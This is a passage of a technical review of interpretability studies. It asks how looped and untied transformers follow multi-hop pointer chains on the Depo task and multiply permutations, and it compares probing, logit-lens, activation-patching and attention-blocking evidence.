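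The two models differ in more than looping. Only the looped model starts with its layers' output weights at zero and adds a learned vector before each iteration. The vector is not essential, since three of four seeds solved the task without it. The starting weights could matter more. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* reports that looped models with ordinary starting weights gave mixed results from run to run, and Sesodia and colleagues did not train an untied model whose output weights start at zero. But the 16 × 2 and 8 × 2 models had the same starting weights as the other looped models and still failed, so these weights are not enough by themselves to solve the task.

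Sesodia and colleagues argue that the untied model's failure at 0.001 was not due to too little training, because its loss fell by at most 0.023 over the last 70,000 steps. This is weak evidence, since models can improve suddenly after a long plateau. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, one looped model needed over 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four facts, and then very few more steps to reach nineteen.

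The researchers also trained an untied four-layer model on 32 nodes, with about as many parameters as the looped model. It never got past one hop in four seeds. Repeating the block therefore seems to explain why the best looped run reached six hops, but this is only one run out of three.

### A staircase and a late burst

To see how the models reach their answers, Sesodia and colleagues probed the space just before the answer. The table shows the first layer at which each node reaches a selectivity of 0.5 on four-hop questions. Accuracy is the share of first questions the model answers correctly.

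| Model and learning rate | Seed | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 0.001 | 42 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| | 43 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 100% |
| | 44 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 100% |
| | 45 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 100% |
| | 46 | 8 | 12 | never | 32 | 65% |
| Looped, 0.0003 | 42 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 100% |
| | 43 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 100% |
| | 44 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 100% |
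| Untied, 0.0003 | 42 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 100% |
| | 43 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 | 100% |
| | 44 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 | 98% |
| Untied with extra loss, 0.001 | 44 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 28 | 86% |
| | 45 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 | 100% |

The probes in the first five rows read only the end of each iteration, so those numbers are multiples of four.

Suppose A → F → C → H → B is part of the cycle and the question asks for four hops from A. In the looped model with seed 42 at the lower rate, F becomes readable at layer 7, C at layer 12, H at layer 16 and the answer B at layer 20. Sesodia and colleagues call this pattern a staircase. Among the seeds with perfect accuracy, the answer becomes readable anywhere from layer 16 to layer 28, but the nodes never become readable out of order in any looped seed.

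In the untied model that solves the task, almost all the hops and answers first appear between layers 25 and 32. The only exception is the first hop in seed 43, which appears earlier. In seed 44 the answer appears one layer before the third hop, but a one-layer gap means little because it depends on the threshold. The lower learning rate doesn't explain the late burst, because the looped model still forms a staircase at the same rate. In the untied models that failed at a learning rate of 0.001, at most the first hop appears, and only from layer 27 on.

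With the extra loss, the untied model also forms a staircase, though an uneven one. This loss measures how well the states after layers 8, 16 and 24 predict the next token. Its targets include the answer but never the intermediate nodes. Those nodes still become readable at earlier layers than without the loss, presumably because it directly rewards progress in the earlier layers.

It is not known why the ordinary untied model starts so late. One possible reason is that its last layers can learn to follow an arrow while the early ones contribute little, whereas in a looped model the weights that learn this in the last iteration also run in the first.

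Late retrieval also occurs without any chain to follow. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, trained models to memorize made-up biographies and measured when facts such as a person's birth city became readable. Looped models reached half of their final score after 23–65% of their layers, depending on how many people they had memorized. Untied models with the same width and number of layers needed 81–88%. When they gave looped models a loss and a separate readout at every iteration, nearly all the information was readable after the first iteration in all eight configurations tested. The layer where a fact appears therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, so a late appearance in Depo doesn't mean the computation needs that many layers.

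### How many hops fit into an iteration

If a looped model carried out exactly one step of an algorithm per iteration, the node h hops away would become readable in iteration h. Sesodia and colleagues tested this with eight-hop questions on models with fewer than eight, exactly eight and more than eight iterations. They included only seeds that reached at least 95% accuracy on these questions, which left eight of the fourteen they had probed.

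In two of three seeds, the 2 × 16 model advanced about one hop per iteration and finished by iteration 12 of 16, after which no further nodes became readable. In the third seed, it reached the answer without most of the intermediate nodes ever becoming readable. The 4 × 8 model advanced about one hop per iteration in all three seeds, although it took two iterations for the first hop and later made up for this by making two hops in one iteration. The 8 × 4 model made several hops per iteration and reached the answer in its fourth and last iteration.

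Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the pace adapts to the number of iterations. However, the three models also differ in block size, and each applies 32 layers in total. All three take roughly three to four layers per hop, so an eight-layer block has room for more lookups than a two-layer block.

A better test keeps the block the same and changes only the number of iterations. The 4 × 4 model solved the task in two of five seeds, so those two runs could answer most eight-hop questions in four iterations. If they walk through the hops in order, they make two hops per iteration on average, twice the pace of the 4 × 8 model. Sesodia and colleagues did not probe them, but the result suggests that the pace adapts to the number of iterations.

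Better evidence comes from a related task, multiplying a sequence of n permutations. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with the same two-layer block on this task. Models trained with n iterations processed one position of the sequence per iteration. Those trained with n/2 iterations processed two, those with n/4 processed four, and those with 2n processed about half a position. The number of training iterations clearly determined the models' speed, but this task gives the permutations in the order in which the model must apply them, while a Depo list is shuffled.

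### Forward walk, backward walk or doubling

The eight-hop results are strong evidence against pointer doubling at the probed token. Doubling would go from the start to the second, fourth and eighth nodes, possibly through the first, and skip the third, fifth, sixth and seventh, but probing the 4 × 8 model reveals all eight nodes in order. The results also don't fit a table finished before the question, because then none of the nodes in between would be readable.

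On a sixteen-node cycle, a node eight hops away is equally far in both directions, so Sesodia and colleagues tested the 2 × 16 model on twelve hops forward, which reaches the same node as four hops backward. The forward walk passes through eleven nodes before the answer, and the backward walk passes through the other three.

All twelve nodes on the forward route, including the answer, reached a peak selectivity between 0.92 and 0.96, while the three backward nodes peaked at 0.29. The forward peaks came later along the route, from iteration 4 for the second node to iteration 16 for the twelfth. The first node did not peak until iteration 7, which the forward walk does not explain. The result was similar with ten hops.

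The score of 0.29 is well above zero, but a probe could reach it by elimination even if the model never goes backward. If the vector contained enough traces of the start node and the twelve forward nodes to rule them out, only three nodes would remain. A guess among those three would be right a third of the time, compared with one in sixteen by chance, which gives a selectivity of about 0.27.

This test makes a forward walk by far the best explanation for the model that Sesodia and colleagues examined, but it covers only one seed of the 2 × 16 model. Other looped models show the same order on shorter questions, where the direction is harder to establish.

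The untied model's algorithm is much less certain. On four-hop questions, only the third hop distinguishes a forward walk from doubling, and in one of the three seeds that hop became readable after the answer. The late burst also leaves few layers for a walk. A model that makes its first hop at layer 25 and one hop per layer after that has made eight by layer 32. It could answer longer questions only if it started earlier, went backward, or used facts it had joined elsewhere. A twelve-hop test on the untied model would help separate these possibilities.

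How long a node stays readable is less useful for identifying the algorithm. In the looped 4 × 8 model, a node's selectivity remains above half its peak for about two iterations after the peak and then fades. This fits a walk that no longer uses the nodes it has passed. But Massoli and colleagues found that in a looped model trained with a fixed number of iterations, earlier nodes stayed readable after later ones appeared, while in a model trained with a varying number they faded. The nodes appeared in order in both models.

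### Work at other tokens

All of these probes read only one token, a space, in prompts of up to 200 tokens, so they could not detect facts stored at the tokens for the list, the start node or the question mark. They also missed part of the answer, because the model predicts the second digit of a two-digit name from the token after that space.

In another multi-hop task, the steps are spread over many tokens. Massoli and colleagues probed the looped models from *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, which follow a chain of relations listed in the prompt. The models have memorized the facts, so the prompt doesn't include the intermediate entities. They found each intermediate entity at the token of the relation that leads to it, so a probe at only the last relation could have missed most of the chain.

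Depo has no separate token for each hop, but its list has a token for every edge, and doubling would use these. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* gives a construction in which the tokens for the edges store which nodes lie within a certain distance. With k layers, for k of at least three, the model can look

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps ahead, which is nine steps with six layers. A probe at the end of the prompt would see only what the last token retrieves from this store.

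*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) presents evidence that trained models can work in a similar way. Its six-layer models read a shuffled list of edges and choose the next step on a path to a goal. The researchers changed individual attention weights, recorded which changes affected the answer, and traced the important ones back to the input. In the trained models, but not in an untrained one, they found tokens that stored sets of reachable nodes and merged them from layer to layer. The sets could in theory double in size at each layer, but the models often merged smaller ones, probably because they had more layers than they needed. These models had no causal mask, so any token could use any edge, which gave them more places to merge sets than a Depo model has.

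The models of Sanford and colleagues had a causal mask. In one six-layer model, on a sixteen-hop example, the heads they examined in layers two to six matched jumps of one, one, two, three and eight hops across all positions of the text, which is close to doubling but not exact. Training may explain why these models learned to approximate doubling and the looped Depo models apparently did not. Sanford and colleagues required an answer at every position, so computing jumps was useful throughout the text, whereas Depo requires them only for the questions.

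Two explanations remain possible for the untied Depo model because some of its tokens were not probed. Its first 24 layers may do little, with the whole walk taking place in the last eight. Alternatively, the model may use those 24 layers to join edges at the list tokens, then collect the results at the space before the answer. Probes for two-hop and four-hop successors at the list tokens could distinguish the two. If the second explanation is right, the untied model does much of its computation before the query, as Allen-Zhu's remark suggests.

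The looped model could also prepare some facts in the list. The staircase shows that the model doesn't jump straight to the answer, but it doesn't show that each hop uses only one edge from the list.

### How much depth models spend on longer questions

Another way to study the steps is to let the model set the number of iterations. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* does this for Depo with cycles of up to 50 nodes and up to four hops. Each token passes through an ordinary layer, then a repeated block up to six times, then a final ordinary layer. The number of repetitions can differ between tokens. Training rewards correct answers and penalizes extra repetitions.

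One version of the model sets the number of repetitions for each token in advance, based on the state after the first layer. The other determines after each repetition whether to continue. In both, the average number of repetitions at the answer tokens rose with the number of hops, although training never specified how many to use. The second version tended to use fewer.

Walking would produce this rise, but so would doubling. If the model has to build every jump from scratch, questions with one, two and four hops take one, two and four lookups by walking, and one, two and three by doubling. The questions have at most four hops, so the two methods differ by only one lookup. The researchers did not probe for intermediate nodes, so the rise shows that longer questions get more computation but not which algorithm uses it.

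*Loop, Think, & Generalize* found a similar rise on memorized facts, using a rule that stops the loop once the output is stable and confident. The relation is weaker in ordinary language models. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested models on family stories that require combining several relationships. It found limited evidence that pretrained models use more layers for longer chains of relationships, and clearer evidence after fine-tuning on the task.

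Each token in the list has its own repetition count, so these counts could also help test whether the model does work before the query. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* reports such counts for arithmetic expressions but not for the Depo list. On arithmetic, the version that sets the count in advance used more repetitions on certain operators when the part of the expression just before them was larger. The penalty on repetitions applies to every token, so training favors stopping early wherever further work does not improve the model's answers. If list tokens still used many repetitions, and used more when their edges connected to earlier ones, this would suggest that the model was preparing facts for the questions and not just producing them as a by-product.

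## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

The staircase in the looped models shows which nodes a probe can read after each layer, but later layers may not use those nodes. A two-hop successor that a probe finds at the list tokens in the last layer cannot affect the answer to a question, because no attention follows that layer.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the final layers, probes could accurately read the count from the vectors for the parts of the image that showed the objects, but changing those vectors had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, changing the vectors for the same parts did affect the answer, although probes could hardly read the count from them.

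A fact can also become useless even though later layers can still reach it. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained looped transformers to follow chains of memorized relations between entities. In one type of model, each relation's token holds the entity reached so far, and the next token uses it for the next hop. They copied the vector holding such an entity to a later place in the chain. When the vector came from the iteration that had just computed the entity, the score for the correct next hop was 0.650. When it came from later iterations, the entity was still readable 96.9% of the time, but the score fell to 0.038. Adding one fixed direction to this older vector raised the score to 0.698. The vector evidently also encodes whether the entity is ready for use, which a probe for the entity alone would miss.

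### Reading a state with the model's own output head

The logit lens takes the vector x_t at the space before the answer, after iteration t, and treats it as if the model had finished:

p_t = softmax(W · norm(x_t)).

Here norm is the model's final rescaling and W is its output head. Suppose the walk from A goes through F, C and H. If the lens gives H a high probability after iteration 3, the model would have answered H if it had stopped there. The researcher trains no new parameters, so the lens cannot do part of the computation itself, as a powerful probe might.

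Sesodia and colleagues applied the lens to eight-hop questions in the eight seeds they had used to test hops per iteration. The lens followed the walk in one seed of each model.

| Model | Seeds | What the lens shows in the seed that follows the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 3 | Hops 4 to 7, each after the iteration with the same number (probability 0.53 for hop 4 and 1.00 for hop 7) |
| 2 × 16 | 3 | Hop 6 after iteration 8 (0.77), hop 7 after iterations 10 to 12 (up to 0.98) |
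| 8 × 4 | 2 | Hop 4 after iteration 2 (0.46), hop 6 after iteration 3 (0.41) |

In the other five seeds, the lens showed only the answer, even though probes could decode the intermediate nodes in most of those seeds. The lens result is weak evidence against a walk because training rewards the model for putting the final answer in a form that the output head can read, while earlier nodes can take any form that the next iteration can use.

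In the successful 4 × 8 seed, the lens never gave a node a probability above 0.10 once the walk had passed it, although probes could still read that node for about two more iterations. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the head reads only the current node from a vector that still contains earlier ones. The lens cannot show whether the next iteration is equally selective.

### A model that answers without readable steps

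One seed of the 2 × 16 model answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, but hops 2 to 7 never reached the selectivity threshold of 0.5. On four-hop questions it was right 96% of the time, and its selectivity peaked at 0.33 for hop 2 and 0.30 for hop 3, compared with 0.96 for both in another seed. After iteration 13, the lens gave hop 2, hop 3 and the answer a probability of 0.28 each. The answer reached 0.91 only after the last iteration.

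The vector may have contained all three nodes but not their order. As in the test for a backward walk, guessing among the three would give a selectivity of about 0.27, close to the observed values. The model could also have joined edges at the list tokens, where Sesodia and colleagues did not probe, or stored the nodes in a nonlinear form.

Liang and colleagues also found models that gave correct answers while their early steps were hard to read, mainly on tasks where different intermediate values can lead to the same answer. A model can merge such values without making mistakes. That explanation does not work for permutations, which never merge nodes, so a model that walks has to keep the nodes apart in some form.

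### Giving one run the state of another

Activation patching tests use directly. Take the list from the last two sections:

C H, A F, G D, F C, D A, B E, H B, E G

The receiver prompt has this list and the question "5 hops from A", whose answer is E. The donor prompt has the same list and the question "5 hops from G", whose answer is H. The researcher runs the donor and saves its vector at the space before the answer after, say, iteration 2. The researcher then runs the receiver to the same point, replaces its vector with the donor's, and runs the remaining iterations. If the model now answers H, the donor's vector contained enough information for the remaining iterations to finish the donor's question.

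This result would not reveal whether the vector contained the start node G, the node A that the donor reaches after two hops, or the finished answer H. All three lead to H because the list is the same.

A donor with a different permutation can separate them. Suppose the donor also starts at A, but its cycle is

A → H → D → F → B → G → C → E → A.

After two hops the donor is at D. If its vector holds only the current node and the number of hops left, the receiver should continue from D along its own arrows, through A and F to C. The donor's own answer would be G and the receiver's would be E, so an answer of C would show that the model had combined the donor's first two hops with the receiver's last three.

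Sesodia and colleagues ran both tests on the 4 × 8 model with six-hop questions, using 2,000 answers per seed.

| Seed | Same permutation: share of donor's answers | Different permutations: share of combined answers |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 100% when the patch comes after iteration 6 or later | 19% after iteration 5 |
| 43 | 100% from iteration 2 | At most 6% |
| 44 | 100% from iteration 2 | At most 6% |
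| 45 | 97% after iteration 2, at least 99.8% later | At most 6% |
| 46 | 46–70% from iteration 2 | At most 6% |

Chance is about 6%. Seed 46 is weak in the first test partly because it answers only 76% of six-hop questions correctly without any patch. In the second test, the 2 × 16 model also stayed at or near chance in every seed.

The first test is strong evidence that the later iterations depend on the patched state. In three of the seeds, that state already contains almost everything specific to the question by iteration 2. Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the model uses the staircase, but the test doesn't establish this, because a state that held only the start node would also pass.

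The second test could have settled this, but it failed, and there are several possible explanations. The donor's vector may include arrows collected from the donor's own list, which contradict the receiver's list unless the permutation is the same. The scoring may also be too strict, because it seems to assume one hop per iteration, while the 4 × 8 model needs about two iterations for its first hop. In the example, a donor that had only reached H after two iterations would lead the receiver to D instead of C, which the test would count as a failure.

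Liang and colleagues succeeded with a similar test. They replaced the state at the answer token with one from another chain. The model then applied the receiver's next relation to the donor's entity in 100% of cases at hop 5 and about 95% at hop 14, although training had stopped at eleven hops. Their models had memorized the relations, so the same facts held for both donor and receiver. They also checked the next entity rather than an answer several hops later. Sesodia and colleagues could make the same check on Depo by probing for the next node right after the patch.

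### Ways in which patching misleads

Two-digit answers caused a problem in these experiments. When Sesodia and colleagues patched only the space before the answer, the first digit changed, but the second digit became the donor's in fewer than a tenth of cases. The second digit comes from the vector at the first digit, so they patched that vector too. The version of Depo in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* avoids this problem by using single-token names. In Depo2, a researcher would have to patch as many as seven tokens.

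If two tokens hold the fact that A reaches C, removing it from only one may also change nothing, even though the model needs the fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes factual recall in language models as redundant in this way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes restoring an answer by patching in a state, which shows that the state was sufficient, from destroying an answer by patching, which shows that the original state was necessary. It also recommends a continuous measure, such as the difference between two answers' logits. On Depo, this could reveal a shift toward the combined answer that was too small to change what the model wrote.

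The most serious problem with patching is that it can create states that never occur in normal runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie in a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the origin. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But it may activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and that pathway can still produce the predicted answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes the disagreement among researchers about how often this happens.

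The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks for unnatural states by measuring how far a patched vector a lies from the mean μ of natural ones, given their covariance Σ:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

By default, the check flags any vector with D above 2, which would be far too low a threshold for the Depo models. If vectors of 256 numbers follow a normal distribution, a typical natural one has a D of about √256 = 16, so a researcher should compare patched vectors with a held-out set of natural ones. Even then, the check would miss the problem with donors from another permutation, because their vectors are natural and only the combination with the receiver's list is unnatural.

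### A proposed test of positional parsing

Allen-Zhu mentions only probing in the remark about positional parsing and preprocessing. No one seems to have published interventions on Depo for either strategy, so the tests below are proposals.

In the list above, two names have F on their left: G, which follows "A F", and C in "F C". C is a target and G is a source. If the model uses this difference to answer "one hop from F", exchanging the two marks should change its answer from C to G. If u is a direction of length one that encodes the mark, the exchange is

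h_C′ = h_C + (u · h_G − u · h_C) u

h_G′ = h_G + (u · h_C − u · h_G) u.

The rest of the two vectors, including the names, stays the same. The researcher would repeat the exchange at each layer, because it would have no effect after the model has used the mark.

The direction of the source-target probe may be a bad choice for u, though it is the obvious one. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that directions from ordinary least-squares probes could read a variable well but fail to change it. Adding a penalty on large weights, with its strength chosen by how well the interventions worked, largely solved the problem. So if the model still answers C, the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction, or the model may rely on the distance between tokens instead of a mark.

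The average difference between targets and sources is another candidate for u. Liang and colleagues used such a direction in their other type of looped model, which marks each relation as still to be used or already used. At the fourteenth relation, replacing the "unused" state with a later one reduced accuracy to 9.4%. Adding the average difference restored it to 93.8%, the accuracy without intervention, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%. They had estimated the difference only at the fifth to eleventh relations, so the mark was not specific to the relations used to estimate it. A Depo researcher could estimate u on some names and swap marks on others.

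### A proposed test of preprocessing

Suppose the question is "5 hops from A", and a researcher runs the model up to some layer and then changes the stored arrow F → C to F → G. A model that looks up arrows after the question will go through F, G, D and A and answer F, while a model that has already joined the arrows will still answer E.

The closest published experiment is in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained six-layer models on mazes written as shuffled lists of connections between neighboring cells, separated by semicolons. Attention heads in the first layer gathered each connection at the semicolon after it. When the researchers switched individual connections on or off in the vectors at those semicolons, the models often changed their paths to match. Adding connections worked better than removing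 them, and earlier attempts with directions from linear probes had struggled. The researchers made their edits right after the first layer, so the experiment does not show whether the models join connections before they need them.

The simplest way to make the edit on Depo is to replace the vector at C in "F C" with the vector at G from a list that has "F G" in the same place. This has three drawbacks. The vector at C can also hold the joined facts that A reaches C and F reaches H, which the patch would remove too. The edited list is no longer a permutation, because two arrows lead to G and none to C. A model that walks backward from A, through D and G, might also answer E without having prepared anything.

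Changing three arrows at once avoids all of these problems. The receiver and donor lists could be:

F C, D A, E G, C H, A F, G D, B E, H B

F G, D C, E A, C H, A F, G D, B E, H B

The second list is also a single cycle, A → F → G → D → C → H → B → E → A, and five hops from A lead to H. Within each list, the first three pairs share no names with one another, so their tokens cannot hold joined facts. The researcher replaces the vectors of these three pairs with the donor's after a chosen layer. A model that looks up arrows after that layer should answer H, whether it walks forward or backward, while a model that has already joined them should still answer E.

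The result depends on the layer at which the patch is applied. A patch before the first layer is the same as changing the prompt, so any model that solves the task will answer H. If the patch comes very late, a walking model has already read the arrows and will also answer E. The question "one hop from F" can serve as a control. If the same patch changes that answer from C to G, the model still reads F's arrow after the chosen layer. A walking model needs this arrow even later for "5 hops from A", where it is the second step, provided it starts both questions at about the same layer. Answering G to the control and E to the five-hop question would therefore be good evidence of preprocessing.

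Researchers could first try such an edit on models whose attention maps suggest the result. The small model in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) first copies each source to its target, then follows one hop per layer from the question. It should therefore follow an edited second arrow. The k-hop models of Sanford and colleagues build longer jumps throughout the text, so they should keep the old answer if the edit comes after those jumps are built.

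### Blocking attention from the question to the list

A researcher can also block attention from the question tokens to the list tokens in every layer above a chosen one, by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax so that their weights become zero. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) blocks attention in several neighboring layers at once, because information can move in any of them. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocks attention in the last two layers from the final token to tokens that hold intermediate results. On Depo, the block would have to cover every token after the list, or the information could still arrive through another token in the question.

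If a model copies source names in its first layer and then follows one arrow per layer, blocking access to the list above layer 5 limits it to four hops. Each further hop requires access for one more layer. A model that prepares its answers in advance needs access only briefly, after those answers are ready. In the ideal sixteen-hop case described earlier, the question could read the answer in layer 6 alone, while a model that follows one arrow per layer could make at most one hop if it had access to the list only in that layer.

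Blocking one pair at a time, in all layers, would be more precise. It would leave attention within the list untouched, so the model could still join arrows there. With the list that begins "C H, A F", the algorithms need different pairs for "5 hops from A":

| Algorithm | Pairs that the question has to read |
|---|---|
| Forward walk | A F, F C, C H, H B and B E |
| Backward walk | D A, G D and E G |
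| Four-hop jump prepared in the list, then one hop | H B and B E |
| Five-hop fact prepared in the list | H B |

"H B" appears last among the pairs on the forward route, so it is the earliest place where the model can complete the four-hop or five-hop fact. The model could also copy the fact to "E G", the only later pair, and then blocking "H B" alone might have no effect.

Blocking changes the model's computation even when the blocked tokens contain nothing useful. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore compares the effect of each block with the effect of blocking other connections in the same layers. In Depo, the controls are the pairs that an algorithm does not need. If blocking "G D" lowers accuracy as much as blocking "F C", the experiment has not distinguished a forward walk from a backward one.

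## Telling algorithms apart when the task is to multiply permutations

Most of the tests that could show how a model uses its internal states on Depo have been proposed but not yet run. Researchers have gone further on a related task, multiplying a sequence of permutations. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) described the probing and patching results that each of four candidate algorithms would produce, then compared trained models with these descriptions.

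### A running product

The model reads a sequence of permutations of three or five objects, one token per permutation. After each one, it has to give the order in which the objects now stand. Suppose three objects start in the order A B C:

| Step | Permutation | New order | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two | B A C | Odd |
| 2 | Move the first to the end | A C B | Odd |
| 3 | Swap the first and the last | B C A | Even |

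The order after each step is the running product, or state. Its parity is whether the number of swaps needed to produce it is odd or even. Step 2 takes two swaps, so it leaves the parity unchanged, while steps 1 and 3 each flip it.

The order of the steps matters, because the same three permutations applied in reverse order bring the objects back to A B C. Grouping the steps differently does not change the result. Steps 2 and 3 together always swap the last two objects, and applying this combined permutation to B A C gives B C A, as before. Parity is simpler than the full product because it depends only on how many of the permutations are odd, so it is even in both orders.

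The task is a simple model of any process whose state changes step by step, such as the position of the pieces in a game or the values of variables in a program. In 1986, David Barrington showed that many such problems, including the evaluation of logical expressions, reduce to multiplying permutations of five objects. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can multiply permutations of three objects in sequences of any length, but for five objects the number of layers has to grow with the length if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that this growth can be slow, because the length a transformer can handle increases exponentially with its number of layers.

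Following h hops in Depo amounts to multiplying one permutation by itself h times, but the model first has to find the arrows in a shuffled list. In the product task, the permutations arrive in the order the model needs them, so the causal mask never hides one. Every position also has its own correct answer, which researchers can use as a label.

### Four algorithms and their signatures

Li and colleagues use "signature" for the pattern that a measurement should show if a model runs a given algorithm.

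In the sequential algorithm, each layer multiplies the running product by one more permutation. In the associative algorithm, each layer joins neighboring blocks, so that tokens hold products of two permutations, then four, then eight. If P_k(t) is the product of the k permutations ending at token t, each layer doubles the length of the block:

P_2k(t) = P_k(t − k) · P_k(t).

This is the counterpart of pointer doubling, and it takes seven layers for 100 permutations.

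The parallel algorithm finds the whole product in a fixed number of layers. It works for three objects because each of their permutations is a rotation, alone or combined with one particular swap. Moving a swap past a rotation reverses the rotation. The model can therefore add up the rotations modulo 3, reversing each one that has an odd number of swaps before it.

In the parity-associative algorithm, early layers compute the parity of every running product in parallel, and the model gets the remaining information by joining blocks, as in the associative algorithm.

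A probe for the state should distinguish the sequential algorithm from the associative one. In sequences of 100 permutations, the sequential algorithm has computed about 5% of the running products after layer 5, and the associative algorithm has computed 32%. A state probe cannot separate the associative algorithm from the parity-associative one, because the two give similar curves across layers. We can tell them apart with a parity probe, which should succeed in the early layers only if the model computes parity separately.

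The second measurement is prefix patching, a form of activation patching. The researcher takes a "clean" sequence and makes a "corrupted" copy in which only the first permutation is different. Because permutations are reversible, the two final products always differ. The researcher then runs the corrupted sequence, replaces the vectors of all tokens up to token t after layer l with those from the clean run, and calculates

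(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted),

where D is the log probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A result of 1 means that the patch fully restores the clean answer. If D is −6 in the corrupted run, 6 in the clean run and 0 after the patch, the result is 0.5.

Information about the first permutation starts at the first token and moves toward the last. A patch works only if it covers the token that holds this information at the patched layer. The table shows how many of the eight tokens the patch must cover to restore the answer fully, assuming that any parallel computation happens in the model's first layer.

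| Algorithm | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Parallel | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, both answers of the same parity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, answers of different parity | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the last case, a patch of two or four tokens still restores the part of the answer that comes from joining blocks, but the parity stays wrong. Averaged over both kinds of pair, the results should show a region where the patch restores about half of the answer.

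### Two algorithms in the trained models

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each number of objects and kept 10% for analysis. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes, starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained on ordinary text. Most experiments used a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters. They computed the loss on the running product at every position.

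This Pythia model has twelve layers, so if it multiplied in one permutation per layer, it could get no further than the thirteenth. It succeeds on much longer sequences, which rules out the plain sequential algorithm.

The probes and patches showed two groups of models. In both, the accuracy of the state probe rose roughly exponentially with depth, and patches had to cover exponentially longer prefixes. One group matched the associative signature. In the other, the parity-associative group, parity became readable in early layers, and the patching results had the predicted region of partial restoration. Probing and patching always placed a model in the same group. Both groups appeared for three and for five objects, even among runs that differed only in training data order.

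Further patching confirmed that parity was the missing information in the region of partial restoration. When the clean and corrupted answers had the same parity, the parity-associative models behaved like the associative ones. When the parities differed, patches in this region led to answers with the wrong parity. In models for three objects, the state probe gave the correct order a probability of about 1/3 after roughly the second layer, which fits a model that has narrowed the six possible orders to the three with the right parity.

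The attention heads provide independent evidence. The parity of a product depends on the number of odd permutations, so a head that computes parity might attend mainly to the odd ones. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest scores in parity-associative models were 90% for permutations of three objects and 84% for five. No head in the associative models scored above 6%.

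How these models represent the rest of the state is less clear. For three objects, the vectors form a triangular prism, with parity along one axis and three clusters around it, but the orders that share a cluster change from run to run. For five objects, the vectors form four clusters based on the position of the first object, with two positions sharing a cluster. Li and colleagues think the models may combine this information by memorization or rules of thumb. Researchers also disagree about how a network multiplies just two permutations.

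### Why parity is a shortcut

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) explain why a model would be likely to learn parity. They consider a model that has access to which permutations are in the sequence and how often each occurs, but not their order. For sequences of at least three permutations, they prove which properties of the product such a model can always determine correctly. When the inputs can be any permutation of three, four or five objects, these are exactly the properties that depend on parity alone.

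A model that has learned only parity should therefore guess among the orders with the right parity. Five objects have 120 orders, 60 of each parity, so the guess should be correct 1/60 of the time, or 1.67%. Zhang and Li trained four-layer models with about three million parameters. Beyond the first few positions, these models got the state right in 1.65–1.66% of the cases where they got the parity right. For three objects, the prediction is 33.33% and the models reached 33.32–33.39%. Zhang and Li also trained models on only the 60 even permutations of five objects, where parity gives no information, and these models stayed at chance.

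Learning can also stop at parity. After five million training steps in one run on four objects, the model tracked the state exactly through only nine positions. At positions 17 to 100, it gave the right parity 99.67% of the time but found the right state in only 8.28% of those cases, close to the 1/12 expected from guessing. The parity-associative models of Li and colleagues did go on to learn the rest. The two sets of experiments differ in model size, depth and training, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

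Zhang and Li did not find the associative algorithm in small models for five objects. They trained 36 seeds at each depth of four, eight and twelve layers, and parity came first in 33, 28 and 31 of them, respectively. None looked associative within the training budget. They also ran the released code of Li and colleagues once for five objects, at reduced numerical precision, but the model stayed at chance and they excluded it. This single run is weak evidence against the original result, but the associative algorithm evidently does not appear under all conditions. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers on similar products also failed beyond a certain length, which grew with the number of layers. Models that wrote down each running product, however, were fully accurate on products of up to 128 even permutations of five objects.

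### When a parity probe fails

The parity probe failed at every layer in some of Li and colleagues' associative models and succeeded only at the last layer in others. Every state has a definite parity, so a model that encodes the state also contains its parity in some form, even where the probe failed. A linear probe can miss it, much as the Othello probes missed the discs' color.

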